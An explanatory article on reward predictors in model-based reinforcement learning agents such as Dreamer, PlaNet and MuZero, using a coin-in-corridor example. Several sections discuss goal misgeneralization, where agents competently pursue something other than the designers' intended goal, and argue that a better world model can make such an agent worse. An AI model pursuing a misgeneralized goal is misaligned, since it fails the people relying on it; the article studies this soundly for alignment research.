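# Learned Reward Predictors in Model-Based Agents: World Model or Goal?

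## What a reward predictor is and how it is trained

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, an agent acts in an environment and, after each action, receives a number called the reward that scores how well things are going. A reward predictor is a part of the agent, usually a small neural network, that learns to predict this number. Engineers train it by regression, adjusting it to bring its predictions closer to the rewards the agent received. The agent then uses these predictions when it learns or chooses how to act.

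A reward predictor's forecasts can be wrong. Suppose an agent trained to fetch a coin walks away from it towards the place where coins used to lie, and its reward predictor forecasts high reward there. On one description, the agent has learned the wrong goal and wants to be at that place. On another, it still has its original goal but is mistaken about what is rewarded. Both descriptions fit the behaviour equally well. Choosing between them, or rejecting both, requires a view about what sort of thing a reward predictor is, and researchers disagree about that.

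### States, rewards and values

At each time step the agent is in a state $s$, which is everything about its situation that affects what happens next. It takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a next state $s'$ and a reward $r$. The reward signal is the number the agent receives, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. This rule lies outside the agent, in something such as a game's scoring code or a human trainer's judgement. The agent usually receives the numbers but not the rule.

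Textbooks state the agent's task as maximising the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives on the fifth move adds $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, to the return. A value function is a learned estimate of this return from a given state. Unlike a reward predictor, it includes rewards that come later. A square next to the coin gives no reward, so a good reward predictor outputs 0 there, while a good value function outputs something close to 1. The policy is the learned mapping from what the agent perceives to what it does.

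A model-free agent adjusts its policy or value function directly from the rewards it receives, without predicting what the environment will do. A model-based agent also learns to predict its environment, and uses the predictions to plan or to train on imagined experience. Reward predictors are used mainly in model-based agents, because an imagined step brings no real reward and the agent needs a predicted one instead.

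### Why the predictor counts as part of the model

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, defines a model as anything an agent can use to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. The response consists of a next state and a reward, so a full model is a probability distribution $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ over both, given the current state and action. Summing this distribution over rewards gives a dynamics model, which predicts the next state. A reward predictor estimates the expected reward under the same distribution.

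Dyna, a family of agents that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, alternates between acting in the world and practising on a learned model of it. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes the world as a box that takes in an action and outputs a next state and a reward. The "world model" is meant to mimic the box, so it has to output both as well. In Sutton's demonstration, a maze on a 6-by-9 grid, entering the goal square gave a reward of 1 and every other move gave 0. The agent knew none of this beforehand, and it learned where the walls and the reward were in the same way, as facts about what follows each action.

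Current work still treats the reward predictor as part of the world model. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) presents Dreamer, a widely used family of model-based agents, as Dyna scaled up to images, and lists the reward predictor among the world model's components. *DreamerNav*, a paper on robot navigation, describes world models as mapping a state and an action to future states and rewards.

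The textbook puts the reward predictor in the model as an engineering convention. A planner has to predict both where a sequence of actions leads and how much reward it brings, so it is convenient to keep both predictions in one module. Safety researchers have sometimes divided the agent differently. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separate an agent's capabilities from its goals, which they say roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics and understanding the reward function. Under that division, a reward predictor belongs with the agent's goals.

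### The regression loss

In its simplest form, training compares the prediction $\hat r_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, with the reward $r$ that the agent received:

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat r_\theta(s,a) - r\big)^2$$

Gradient descent gradually adjusts the weights to reduce this error, averaged over many recorded steps. If the same action in the same state sometimes yields a reward of 1 and sometimes 0, the prediction with the lowest average error is the mean reward. The loss depends on how far the prediction is from the reward, not on whether the reward is high or low. Predicting 0.3 for a reward of 0 gives the same loss as predicting 0.7 for a reward of 1, and training lowers the first prediction and raises the second. In this respect, the reward predictor learns the same way as the dynamics model.

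Working systems use more elaborate versions. DreamerV3, the agent that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) present in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, ran with one fixed configuration on more than 150 tasks, and rewards in those tasks differ enormously in size. A plain squared error can blow up on large targets. One remedy is to compress the target first:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\log(|x|+1)$$

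The network learns to output $\mathrm{symlog}(r)$, and the inverse function, symexp, turns its output back into a reward. A reward of 1,000 becomes a target of about 6.9, while rewards near zero hardly change.

Compression has a cost when rewards are noisy. Take a state that pays 0 half the time and 100 the other half. The mean is 50. A network that fits the compressed targets by squared error settles on the average of $\mathrm{symlog}(0)$ and $\mathrm{symlog}(100)$, which converts back to a reward of about 9. For targets that may be noisy, such as rewards, Hafner and colleagues therefore use a different loss, which they call symexp two-hot. The network spreads probability over a row of fixed values, or bins, spaced more and more widely away from zero, and its prediction is the probability-weighted average of the bins. The training target splits each observed reward between the two nearest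 bins. If neighbouring bins stood at 0 and 2, for example, a reward of 0.5 would put weight 0.75 on the lower bin and 0.25 on the upper, and the weighted average would return 0.5. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathrm{twohot}(r)^{\top} \log \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_\theta(h,z)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network's raw output, which softmax turns into probabilities. Dreamer's internal state consists of $h$, a running memory, and $z$, a compact code for the current observation. Under this loss, the best forecast for the noisy state is still 50. The network still estimates the average reward, although it now does so through a classifier. Later agents also use this method. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) calls it "regression-as-classification" and lists it among the components that improved its agent,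 Simulus.

Agents with quite different models train their reward predictors on the same target, the observed reward. MuZero, DeepMind's agent for board games and Atari, does not try to reconstruct its observations. It predicts only the value, policy and reward that its search needs. Machado explains in the lecture course *CMPUT 628 Deep RL* that MuZero's reward estimate still learns to match the reward the agent observed at the corresponding step.

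In Dreamer, the reward loss also trains the shared layers that encode observations, so predicting reward helps determine what the agent represents. Hauri and Zenke measured this effect in their variant of Dreamer by letting the reward predictor learn while blocking its error from reaching those layers. On Crafter, a simplified relative of the game Minecraft, the agent's score fell from 16.2% to 12.7%. This makes it harder to treat the predictor as a module that could be replaced without affecting the rest of the agent.

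### What the training data contain

A reward predictor learns from rewards the agent has received in states it has visited. In Sutton's Dyna, imagined steps update the policy and the value function, but only real steps update the world model. Dreamer likewise trains its world model on recorded experience and its policy on trajectories that the model generates.

A reward predictor has no data for situations the agent has not visited, so its predictions there must come from something else. Sutton's early agents kept their models in tables, and for some of them he filled the blank entries by hand, assuming that an untried action would give no reward and leave the state unchanged. A neural network has no blank entries to fill, because it outputs a number for any input. For an unfamiliar input, that number depends on how training happened to shape the weights.

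Errors about unvisited places can also last, because the agent's own behaviour determines which rewards it observes. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) tested agents in a grid world where an agent that stepped on lava lost a point and the episode ended. Balloch then made the lava safe, which opened a shortcut. Dreamer never found the shortcut, but it adapted fully in the reverse test, where safe lava became harmful. This is probably because an agent that avoids lava collects no evidence that it has become safe, while an agent that crosses lava soon collects evidence that it has become harmful. The reward predictor may not be the only cause of the failure, since Dreamer also had to unlearn the prediction that lava ends the episode.

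### A coin at the end of a corridor

For example, an agent might be trained in a corridor of ten cells. It starts each episode in cell 5 and can step left or right. During training, a coin is always in cell 10, at the right end. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while every other move gives a reward of 0.

The reward predictor has two inputs. The input "coin here" is 1 in the coin's cell and 0 elsewhere. The input "end here" is 2 at the right end and 0 elsewhere; the larger number stands in for a feature that is easier to pick up, as a big wall is easier to pick up than a small coin. The prediction is a weighted sum:

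$$\hat r = w_{\text{coin}} \cdot (\text{coin here}) + w_{\text{end}} \cdot (\text{end here})$$

In cells 1 to 9 both inputs are 0 during training, so the prediction is 0 whatever the weights, and it is correct. In cell 10 the inputs are 1 and 2, and the reward is 1. The data therefore impose a single condition, $w_{\text{coin}} + 2w_{\text{end}} = 1$, on two unknown weights. Infinitely many pairs satisfy it, and they disagree about cells where the coin and the end come apart:

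| Weights (coin, end) | Coin and end together | Coin alone | End alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2, 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3, −1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

All four have a training error of zero. Only the pair in the top row matches the reward function.

Which pair training finds depends on the method. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times that weight's input, so every update in cell 10 moves the two weights in the ratio 1 to 2. Start both at zero and use a step size of 0.1. The first prediction is 0 and falls short by 1, so the weights become 0.1 and 0.2. The prediction is now $0.1 + 2 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. The next update adds 0.05 and 0.1, which brings the prediction to 0.75, and the remaining error halves each time after that. Since the weights always have the form $(k, 2k)$, the prediction is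 $k + 4k = 5k$. It reaches 1 at $k = 0.2$, and training ends at

$$w_{\text{coin}} = 0.2, \qquad w_{\text{end}} = 0.4$$

The predictor now gives $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$ for the coin alone and $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ for the end alone. If someone moves the coin to cell 1, it predicts 0.2 for that cell, where the actual reward is 1, and 0.8 for the end, where the actual reward is 0.

The final weights depend on the starting weights as well as the data. If the weights had started at 0.8 and 0, training would have stopped at 0.84 and 0.08, and the predictor would have predicted a reward of 0.84 for the coin alone. Hafner and colleagues also start the output weights of DreamerV3's reward predictor at zero, because random ones could produce large imaginary rewards early on and delay learning. The layers beneath still start from random values, so the arithmetic from the corridor example does not apply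 directly to a deep network.

If the agent had even once found the coin away from the end, fitting the data would also require $w_{\text{coin}} = 1$, so the weight on the end would have to be 0.

The corridor example is based on a well-known experiment. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin, though they missed it somewhat less often than a player who could not see it. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level during training was enough for agents to find them anywhere.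 The agents of Langosco and colleagues were model-free and had no reward predictor. In the corridor example, the same ambiguity arises inside a reward predictor.

This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization. In situations that differ systematically from training, an agent stays competent but pursues something other than what its designers trained it to achieve. Whether this describes an agent with the corridor's predictor depends on whether the weights 0.2 and 0.4 are part of its world model or its goal.

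There are four main views of how the predictor relates to the agent's goal. In the first, the predictor is the goal, because the agent plans to maximise the predictor's output. In the second, reward shapes the agent's habits and motives without becoming its goal. In the third, we should expect a capable planner to aim at the reward signal itself, and the predictor is its belief about how to get that signal. In the fourth, each reward is evidence about what is valuable, and the predictor is the current estimate of what is valuable.

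## How agents use the reward predictor

Agents use the same kind of reward predictor in quite different ways, and each of the four views fits some of these uses better than others. Some agents never use the predictor's output. Others use it to train a policy or to rank plans just before acting.

One way to tell these uses apart is to imagine replacing the trained predictor with a different one, such as the correct predictor from the corridor example, which has weights 1 and 0. The agent's behaviour might change immediately, change only after engineers retrain the rest of the agent with the new predictor held fixed, or not change at all.

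### Shaping what the agent represents

UNREAL, an agent that DeepMind built for Atari games and 3D mazes, has a reward predictor that is "not used for anything other than shaping the features of the agent". Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) describe the agent in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. They started from a model-free agent called A3C and added tasks that share the network's early layers with the policy. In one of these tasks, the network receives three consecutive frames and classifies the next reward as positive, negative or zero. Training on the classification errors adjusts the shared layers, which gradually become better at picking out the sights that come before a reward.

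Neither the policy nor the value function in UNREAL uses the reward forecasts, so the forecasts don't have to be accurate. Jaderberg and colleagues took advantage of this. Rewards are rare in a maze, so they trained the predictor on equal numbers of rewarded and unrewarded sequences. Suppose one step in a hundred brings a reward. For a view that gives no hint either way, the correct forecast is a 1% chance of reward, but their predictor gives 50%. A planner that relied on such forecasts would greatly overestimate the chance of reward.

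On 13 maze and laser-tag levels, the full agent averaged 87% of expert human performance, against 54% for A3C alone. It also reached A3C's best score about ten times faster. Reward prediction accounts for only part of this gain, since the full agent also practised changing the pixels on its screen and trained its value function further on recorded experience.

In Dreamer, reward prediction seems to have little effect on the shared representation when the agent also learns to reconstruct its images. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) blocked either the reward and value errors or the reconstruction errors from reaching DreamerV3's representation, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap et al., 2020) ran a similar test with DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games, scoring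 agents as a fraction of the human world record. The full agent averaged 0.25, compared with 0.24 when reward errors could not reach the representation and 0.01 when image errors could not. Blocking the reward errors lowered the score in 22 games but raised it in 15.

In these experiments, the reward predictor still learned and supplied the rewards used to train the policy. The results therefore measure only what reward prediction contributes to the representation, not whether Dreamer could work without a reward predictor.

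Hauri and Zenke measured a larger drop on Crafter, probably because their agent did not reconstruct images and so had fewer other signals to learn from. Reward prediction was still not enough on its own, since the score fell to 3.2% when they kept it but removed the objective of predicting the next observation's embedding.

Reward can also determine what a representation leaves out. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* (2026) uses a simulated turbofan engine whose hidden condition has two parts: wear, which builds up slowly, and deposits of dust and other material, which mask the wear until maintenance removes them. The policy had to react to the deposits. An encoder trained with PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, tracked the deposits and discarded the wear. An encoder trained to predict its observations recovered the wear better but ignored the deposits. Reward shaped the PPO encoder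 through policy training rather than through a reward predictor, so the result applies to UNREAL only by analogy. It does suggest how reward could have a lasting effect on an agent without becoming one of its goals, since an agent whose features omit wear cannot respond to wear, whatever its goal is.

Replacing UNREAL's reward predictor after training would not change the agent's behaviour. If training continued, the new predictor's errors would gradually alter the features, which might make the policy learn faster or more slowly. The policy would still learn from real rewards.

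### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

In Dreamer, the predictor stands in for the environment's rewards while the policy trains. An imagined rollout starts from a state in the agent's recorded experience. The policy picks an action, the dynamics model predicts the next state, and the two repeat this for about 15 steps. The reward predictor then assigns a reward to each imagined state, and the value function estimates what would come after the last one. Dreamer combines these numbers into a return, working backwards from the end of the rollout:

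$$R_t^{\lambda} = \hat r_t + \gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,\hat v_{t+1} + \lambda\, R_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big)$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward and $\hat v_{t+1}$ is the value function's estimate for the next state. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the return relies on predicted rewards further along the rollout rather than on the value function. DreamerV2 uses 0.95, which favours the predicted rewards. Training makes an action more probable if it leads to a higher return than the value function estimated, and less probable if the return is lower.

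Almost every reward that shapes the policy is therefore predicted. In one Atari run, DreamerV2's policy learned from 468 billion imagined states, roughly 10,000 times the number of real observations. Hafner and colleagues explain that DreamerV3's value function also trains on recorded trajectories with their actual rewards, at 0.3 times the weight of the imagined ones. This probably corrects some of the predictor's errors in familiar situations.

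In the real environment, DreamerV3 samples actions from its policy without planning. The policy takes the agent's internal state as input, so the agent still needs the encoder and the running memory. It does not use the reward predictor, which could be deleted without changing how the agent acts. *LeWorldModel* (2026) goes further and describes the whole world model in such agents as "no longer required at test time". This is slightly overstated for Dreamer, because the encoder and memory are part of the world model.

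Dreamer 4 separates the reward predictor from the rest of the world model more sharply. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play to find diamonds in Minecraft, without letting it act in the game (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). In the first phase, the model learns only to predict video, given the player's actions. The second phase adds a reward predictor and a policy, which both receive a code for one of 20 tasks. In the third phase, the policy practises on imagined rollouts to increase the predicted reward, while the network that generates the rollouts stays fixed.

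The network is wired so that the task code can influence the reward predictor and the policy but not the predicted video. Hafner and colleagues consider this crucial. Otherwise the model could learn that being asked for a diamond makes one appear, because the two often occur together in the recordings. The textbook definition groups reward with the dynamics, whereas Dreamer 4 groups it with the policy, as something that depends on the task. Neither grouping settles what a reward predictor is, but Dreamer 4 shows that a detailed dynamics model can exist before any reward predictor does.

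The finished agent obtained diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It did better after practising in imagination than after only imitating the human players, most clearly on the harder items. This practice adds no new real rewards, so if the policy finds states that the predictor overrates, the error goes uncorrected. Two features of the training limit the effect of such errors. A penalty keeps the policy close to the behaviour it imitated, and each update uses only whether a return was better or worse than expected, not by how much.

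Suppose an agent trained this way stands in cell 5 of the corridor, and someone has moved the coin from cell 10 to cell 3. All its imagined rollouts began from recorded states in which the coin was in cell 10. Each of the four weight pairs in the earlier table predicts a reward of 1 for reaching cell 10 with the coin there, so all four would have trained the same policy of going right. The forecasts of 0.2 for the coin and 0.8 for the end don't affect what the agent does now. It goes right if its policy responds only to its own position, but if the policy also responds to the coin's position, the training data don't determine what the agent will do.

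Giving this agent the correct predictor would not immediately change its behavior. Retraining the policy on the old rollouts would not change it either, because both predictors give 1 in cell 10. The correct predictor would make a difference only if the rollouts included corridors with the coin in another cell. A policy trained on those rollouts would learn to go left from cell 5 with the correct predictor and right with the original one.

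This conclusion is weaker for agents that keep training after they are deployed. Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026), in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let Dreamer-style agents keep updating their dynamics models, reward predictors and policies during each test episode. In the largest two-dimensional mazes, this raised DreamerV3's average score from 46 to 185. Replacing such an agent's reward predictor could affect its behaviour before the episode ended.

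### Scoring plans before each action

A planning agent uses the reward predictor every time it acts. PlaNet, whose world model Dreamer inherited, has no policy network. It samples many random sequences of actions, uses the dynamics model to predict where each one leads, and adds up the predicted rewards along the way. It then samples new sequences similar to the best ones, and repeats this several times. This search is called the cross-entropy method. PlaNet carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers call this model predictive control, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes as repeatedly solving a finite-horizon control problem with an explicit model.

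In general form, the planner looks for the actions that maximise

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, \hat r(\hat s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) \;+\; \gamma^H\, \hat v(\hat s_{t+H})$$

The horizon $H$ is the number of moves the planner looks ahead, and $\hat s$ is a predicted state. The sum is the total predicted reward within the horizon, and the last term is a value function's estimate of the reward after the horizon. PlaNet leaves this term out, so it doesn't count any reward beyond its horizon.

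TD-MPC2, a later agent used mainly for simulated robots, includes the final value in its score. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (Nhu, Son and Lin, 2025) lists its five networks: an encoder, a dynamics model, a reward predictor, a value function and a policy. The agent does not reconstruct its observations. Its policy suggests actions, but a planner makes the final choice by sampling many action sequences and giving more weight to those with higher scores. Because the reward predictor and the value function are separate networks, the predicted rewards and the final value can be inconsistent.

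Reka, an AI company, compares world models by having each one predict the rewards of five action sequences. A fixed rule then picks the sequence with the highest predicted total, so any difference in choice must come from the predictions. The score depends on how much less real reward the chosen sequence earns than the best of the five.

A planner's reliance on predicted reward also affects which errors matter. Smolyanskiy (2026) trained a PlaNet-style agent on LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The usual measures of prediction error kept improving long after the agent's performance had collapsed. Of 40 measures, a property of the reward predictor best indicated how well the planner would do. The finding comes from one game, whose unusually informative rewards guide the lander throughout its descent, so it may not hold where rewards are rare.

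In the corridor, the predictor's weights now decide what the agent does. Suppose the episode ends at whichever of the two places the agent reaches first, the coin in cell 3 or the right end in cell 10. The coin is two moves from cell 5 and the end is five. With a discount of 0.9 for each move, the planner compares

$$\text{left: } 0.2 \times 0.9^2 = 0.162 \qquad\qquad \text{right: } 0.8 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.472$$

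and goes right. (The general formula above does not discount the first move. Using it here would divide both numbers by 0.9, and the choice would be the same.) The correct predictor gives 0.81 for going left and 0 for going right. If an engineer installed it while the agent stood in cell 5, the agent would turn round on its next move.

The planner can choose correctly even with an imperfect predictor. If the predictor fits the training data, the planner goes left whenever the predicted reward for the coin alone is above about 0.42. The original predictor forecasts 0.2 for the coin and 0.8 for the end, so the planner would go to the coin only if the end were at least 14 moves further away than the coin, and the corridor is too short for that.

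The planner's choice also depends on its horizon. If it looks only four moves ahead and uses no final value, its plans from cell 5 do not reach the end. It scores going left to the coin at 0.162 and going right at 0, so it goes left, even though its reward predictor still overrates the end. Adding a final value learned during training, when reaching the end always brought a reward of 1, raises the score for going right to 0.590, and the planner goes right again.

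With a horizon of one move, the reward predictor does not affect the planner's choice. It predicts no reward in either neighbouring cell, so the planner relies on the final value alone. If the value function has learned only how far each cell is from the right end, going right is worth $0.9^5$, or 0.590. Going left is worth $0.9^7$, or 0.478, because the agent must later turn back and take seven moves in all. The planner therefore goes right, and would still do so with the correct reward predictor. A planner's behaviour can thus depend entirely on its reward predictor or not at all, according to its horizon and value function.

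### Searching a tree of possible moves

MuZero also plans before it acts, but it combines the reward predictor with a value function and a policy at every stage. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe how it works. The agent encodes its current situation as an internal state $z$. From there it builds a tree of imagined moves, extending one branch at a time. At each point in the tree, it follows the action $a$ with the highest value of

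$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

$Q(z,a)$ is the current estimate of the return from taking the action, $\pi(a \mid z)$ is the probability that the policy gives it, and $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action. The factor $c$ is about 1.25 in a search of ordinary size. The second term favours actions that have high probability under the policy and that the search has seldom tried. When the search reaches a new state, the model predicts the reward for the latest move and the value function estimates the return after that. The search uses both numbers to update $Q$ back up the branch. After a set number of these simulations, MuZero chooses a move at random, with higher probability for moves it tried more often.

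The reward predictor affects MuZero's choice only in combination with two other networks. In chess and Go, the only reward comes at the end of the game, so the value function supplies nearly all the information. Predicted rewards contribute more in Atari games, where the agent scores points during play.

The policy also controls which predicted rewards the search computes. Suppose MuZero's policy has learned to go right in the corridor with 95% probability. The search estimates the return from going right at 0.5 and counts an untried action as 0. By the formula, the search goes right roughly a hundred times before it first tries going left. With a budget of 50 simulations, it would never try going left, so it would not use the coin's predicted reward even if that prediction were perfect. This bias also has a benefit. He et al. found that MuZero's model becomes less accurate for behaviour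 that differs from what produced its training data, and the policy steers the search towards moves where the model is more reliable.

Replacing MuZero's reward predictor would immediately change its estimates, but only along the branches its search explores. The policy and value function would still reflect the old training. During retraining, the policy learns to match how often the search tried each move, so the new predicted rewards would gradually affect the policy. The value function learns from a mixture of real rewards and the search's estimates, so it would only partly adjust to the new predictor. The search adds much more to the policy's own choices in some games than in others.

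### Agents that receive a goal instead

A planner has to score the states it imagines, but it can do this without a learned reward predictor. Hauri and Zenke cite DINO-WM (2024) and V-JEPA 2 (2025) as examples of world models for planning. Both learn to predict how their observations will change, with no reward in training. At test time, a person gives the agent a picture of the desired outcome. The agent encodes the picture and looks for actions whose predicted result is close to that encoding. *LeWorldModel* works the same way.

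Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, give a formula for such a planner. It chooses actions to minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{P} \beta_j\,\lVert \hat z_{j} - z^{*}\rVert^2$$

where $z^{*}$ is the encoded goal, $\hat z_j$ is the state predicted $j$ steps ahead, and the weights $\beta_j$ set how much each step counts. Closeness to the goal does the job that predicted reward does in PlaNet. A new picture changes the agent's behaviour at once, without any retraining. In these agents the division between a goal and a model of the world is plain, because the goal arrives from outside.

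With this approach, world2vec scored 826 out of 1,000 at swinging up a pendulum and 895 at moving a jointed arm to a target, close to or better than DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. It scored only 232 at balancing a pole on a cart, where those agents each scored about 900.

The comparison also shows that an agent trained on reward may need to predict very little. Schmidt and colleagues tested whether each model could pick the true state one second ahead from hundreds of alternatives. World2vec did so 71% of the time, DreamerV3 53% and TD-MPC2 12%, although TD-MPC2 scored high on all three tasks. Some of this gap may come from the data, since the test used random behaviour, which world2vec had trained on, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had trained on experience they collected themselves.

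The corridor is still ambiguous when the goal is supplied as a picture. Each situation can be described by the two inputs from the earlier example, "coin here" and "end here". A picture taken during training shows the agent at the coin and at the end together, which is (1, 2). With the coin in cell 3, standing at the coin gives (1, 0), whose squared distance from the goal is 4, and standing at the end gives (0, 2), whose squared distance is 1. A planner that compares the two outcomes therefore goes right, just like the planner with the faulty reward predictor. Given a new picture of the agent at the coin in cell 3, it would go left. The fault here is in the picture, so nobody would say that the agent had a false belief about reward.

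### What competence implies about a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned the dynamics of its environment, whether or not its designers gave it a dynamics model. The environments have no reward function. Instead, the agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent can be any rule that chooses an action based on a history and a goal. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent observes the state fully and acts deterministically.

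The theorem measures competence with two numbers. The depth $n$ is the greatest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle. The failure rate $\delta$ says how far it may fall short of the best possible agent: its chance of success on every such goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. An observer who can question the agent about its choices can then compute an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

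$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

When $P = 0.5$ and the failure rate is 10%, the estimate is within 0.24 of $P$ at a depth of 11 and within about 0.07 at a depth of 101. Agents that can carry out longer sequences of subgoals must contain more accurate models.

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals that cannot both be achieved. For example, one goal might be for an action to succeed at most 30 times in 100 attempts, and the other for it to succeed more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so varying the threshold until its choice switches reveals roughly how often the action succeeds. Richens and colleagues also show that this method fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can choose perfectly without revealing anything useful about the transition probabilities.

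The theorem shows that an observer can recover the dynamics from the agent's choices, but it does not show that the agent contains a separate module for them. Reward does not appear in the theorem, so it does not cover reward predictors. The observer has to know the goal to recover the model. Richens and colleagues contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from an agent's behaviour and a world model.

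An agent trained on reward, like the one in the corridor, gives an observer neither starting point for certain. When it goes right, an observer who assumes that it wants the coin can conclude that its model is wrong. An observer who assumes that its model is right can conclude that it wants the end. Opening the agent up and finding the reward predictor gives the observer more to go on, but how much the predictor explains depends on how the agent uses it:

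| Use of the predictor | Replacing it changes at once | Retraining with the new one changes | Never affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping features (UNREAL) | Nothing | The features that the policy reads | The rewards that train the policy |
| Training a policy in imagination (Dreamer, Dreamer 4) | Nothing | The policy, in situations the rollouts cover | A policy that has stopped training |
| Scoring plans (PlaNet, TD-MPC2) | The choice of plan, for rewards within the horizon | In TD-MPC2, the experience that trains the policy and value function | Choices that depend only on the final value, until that changes |
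| Tree search (MuZero) | Estimates along the branches searched | The policy, and partly the value function | The real rewards in the value function's training |

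## The view that the reward predictor is the agent's goal

A planning agent scores the plans it imagines and carries out the one with the highest score. On the first of the four views, whatever produces that score is the agent's goal, however the agent came to have it, and there is no deeper goal behind it. The planner in the corridor goes right because its reward predictor gives 0.8 for the end and 0.2 for the coin. With other weights, it could go left.

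The agent in *Spacetime Emergence in the Memory of a Learning Agent* (2026) is a nearly pure case of control by a reward predictor. It predicts the next state and the immediate reward for each available action, then picks the action with the largest predicted reward. It looks only one step ahead and adds no estimate of later reward. Apart from a fixed share of random moves for exploration, the reward predictor determines its actions.

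### Goals defined by how an agent chooses

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines an agent as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, which are its goals. The paper is mainly about model-free training of large neural networks, but it uses PlaNet to illustrate the definition because PlaNet's separate reward predictor makes its goals easy to locate.

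One objection to this view is that the predictor is trained by regression, so its output is a forecast like any other. Proponents can accept this because their definition of a goal concerns how an agent chooses, not how it was trained. A network that learns by forecasting can still serve as the agent's goal once a planner ranks outcomes by its output.

Ngo and colleagues say, though, that PlaNet's reward predictor would contain goals only where it has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, and that it is unclear what PlaNet's networks learned. The corridor predictor probably meets this condition. It predicts more reward at the end than at the coin wherever the coin is, so the agent heads for the end in one new corridor after another. A deep network might instead output high numbers for unfamiliar states that have nothing in common. A planner would seek those states out too,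 but its behaviour would look more like malfunction than the pursuit of a goal. Whether a given predictor contains a goal is therefore partly an empirical question, even for people who accept the definition.

An endnote to the paper mentions a stricter reading of "consistently", in which the agent must pursue an outcome even when it is useful for nothing else, so only ends in themselves count as goals. A reward predictor fits this reading better than a value function does, since a value function also gives high scores to states that merely lead to good outcomes.

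### Why a better model of the world can make things worse

Ngo and colleagues also argue that the dynamics model and the reward predictor fail in different ways. An agent with a poor dynamics model acts incompetently in new situations, and improving the model usually helps. But if the reward predictor is systematically biased, a better dynamics model can do harm, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

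The corridor shows how this can happen. The coin is in cell 3, the agent is in cell 5, and the reward predictor has its original weights. This time the dynamics model also wrongly predicts that a wall blocks cell 8. No imagined plan reaches the right end, so going right scores 0, while going left scores 0.162. The agent goes left and collects the coin. If an engineer corrects the dynamics model, going right scores 0.472, and the agent walks to the empty right end and earns nothing. With the correct reward predictor, removing the imaginary wall could never make the agent miss the coin, and it would let the agent reach the coin whenever the coin lay beyond cell 8.

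This is a good reason to keep the two parts separate when diagnosing a failure. It is weaker evidence that the reward predictor is a goal, because correcting one of two false beliefs can also make a decision worse. A traveller who thinks the nine o'clock train leaves at ten past nine, and whose watch runs ten minutes fast, will catch the train because the errors cancel. If someone corrects the watch, the traveller will miss the train, even though the remaining error is clearly a belief. The argument therefore shows that a biased reward predictor can make a more competent agent serve its designers' purpose less well, but some false beliefs can do this too.

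### Means mistaken for ends

In some environments, even a small bias in the reward estimate can lead to very poor performance. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study one kind of bias, in which the estimate gives some credit to states that are only a means of reaching a reward. Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it has a small probability $\epsilon$ at each time step of reaching a halfway state, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to a final state, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state.

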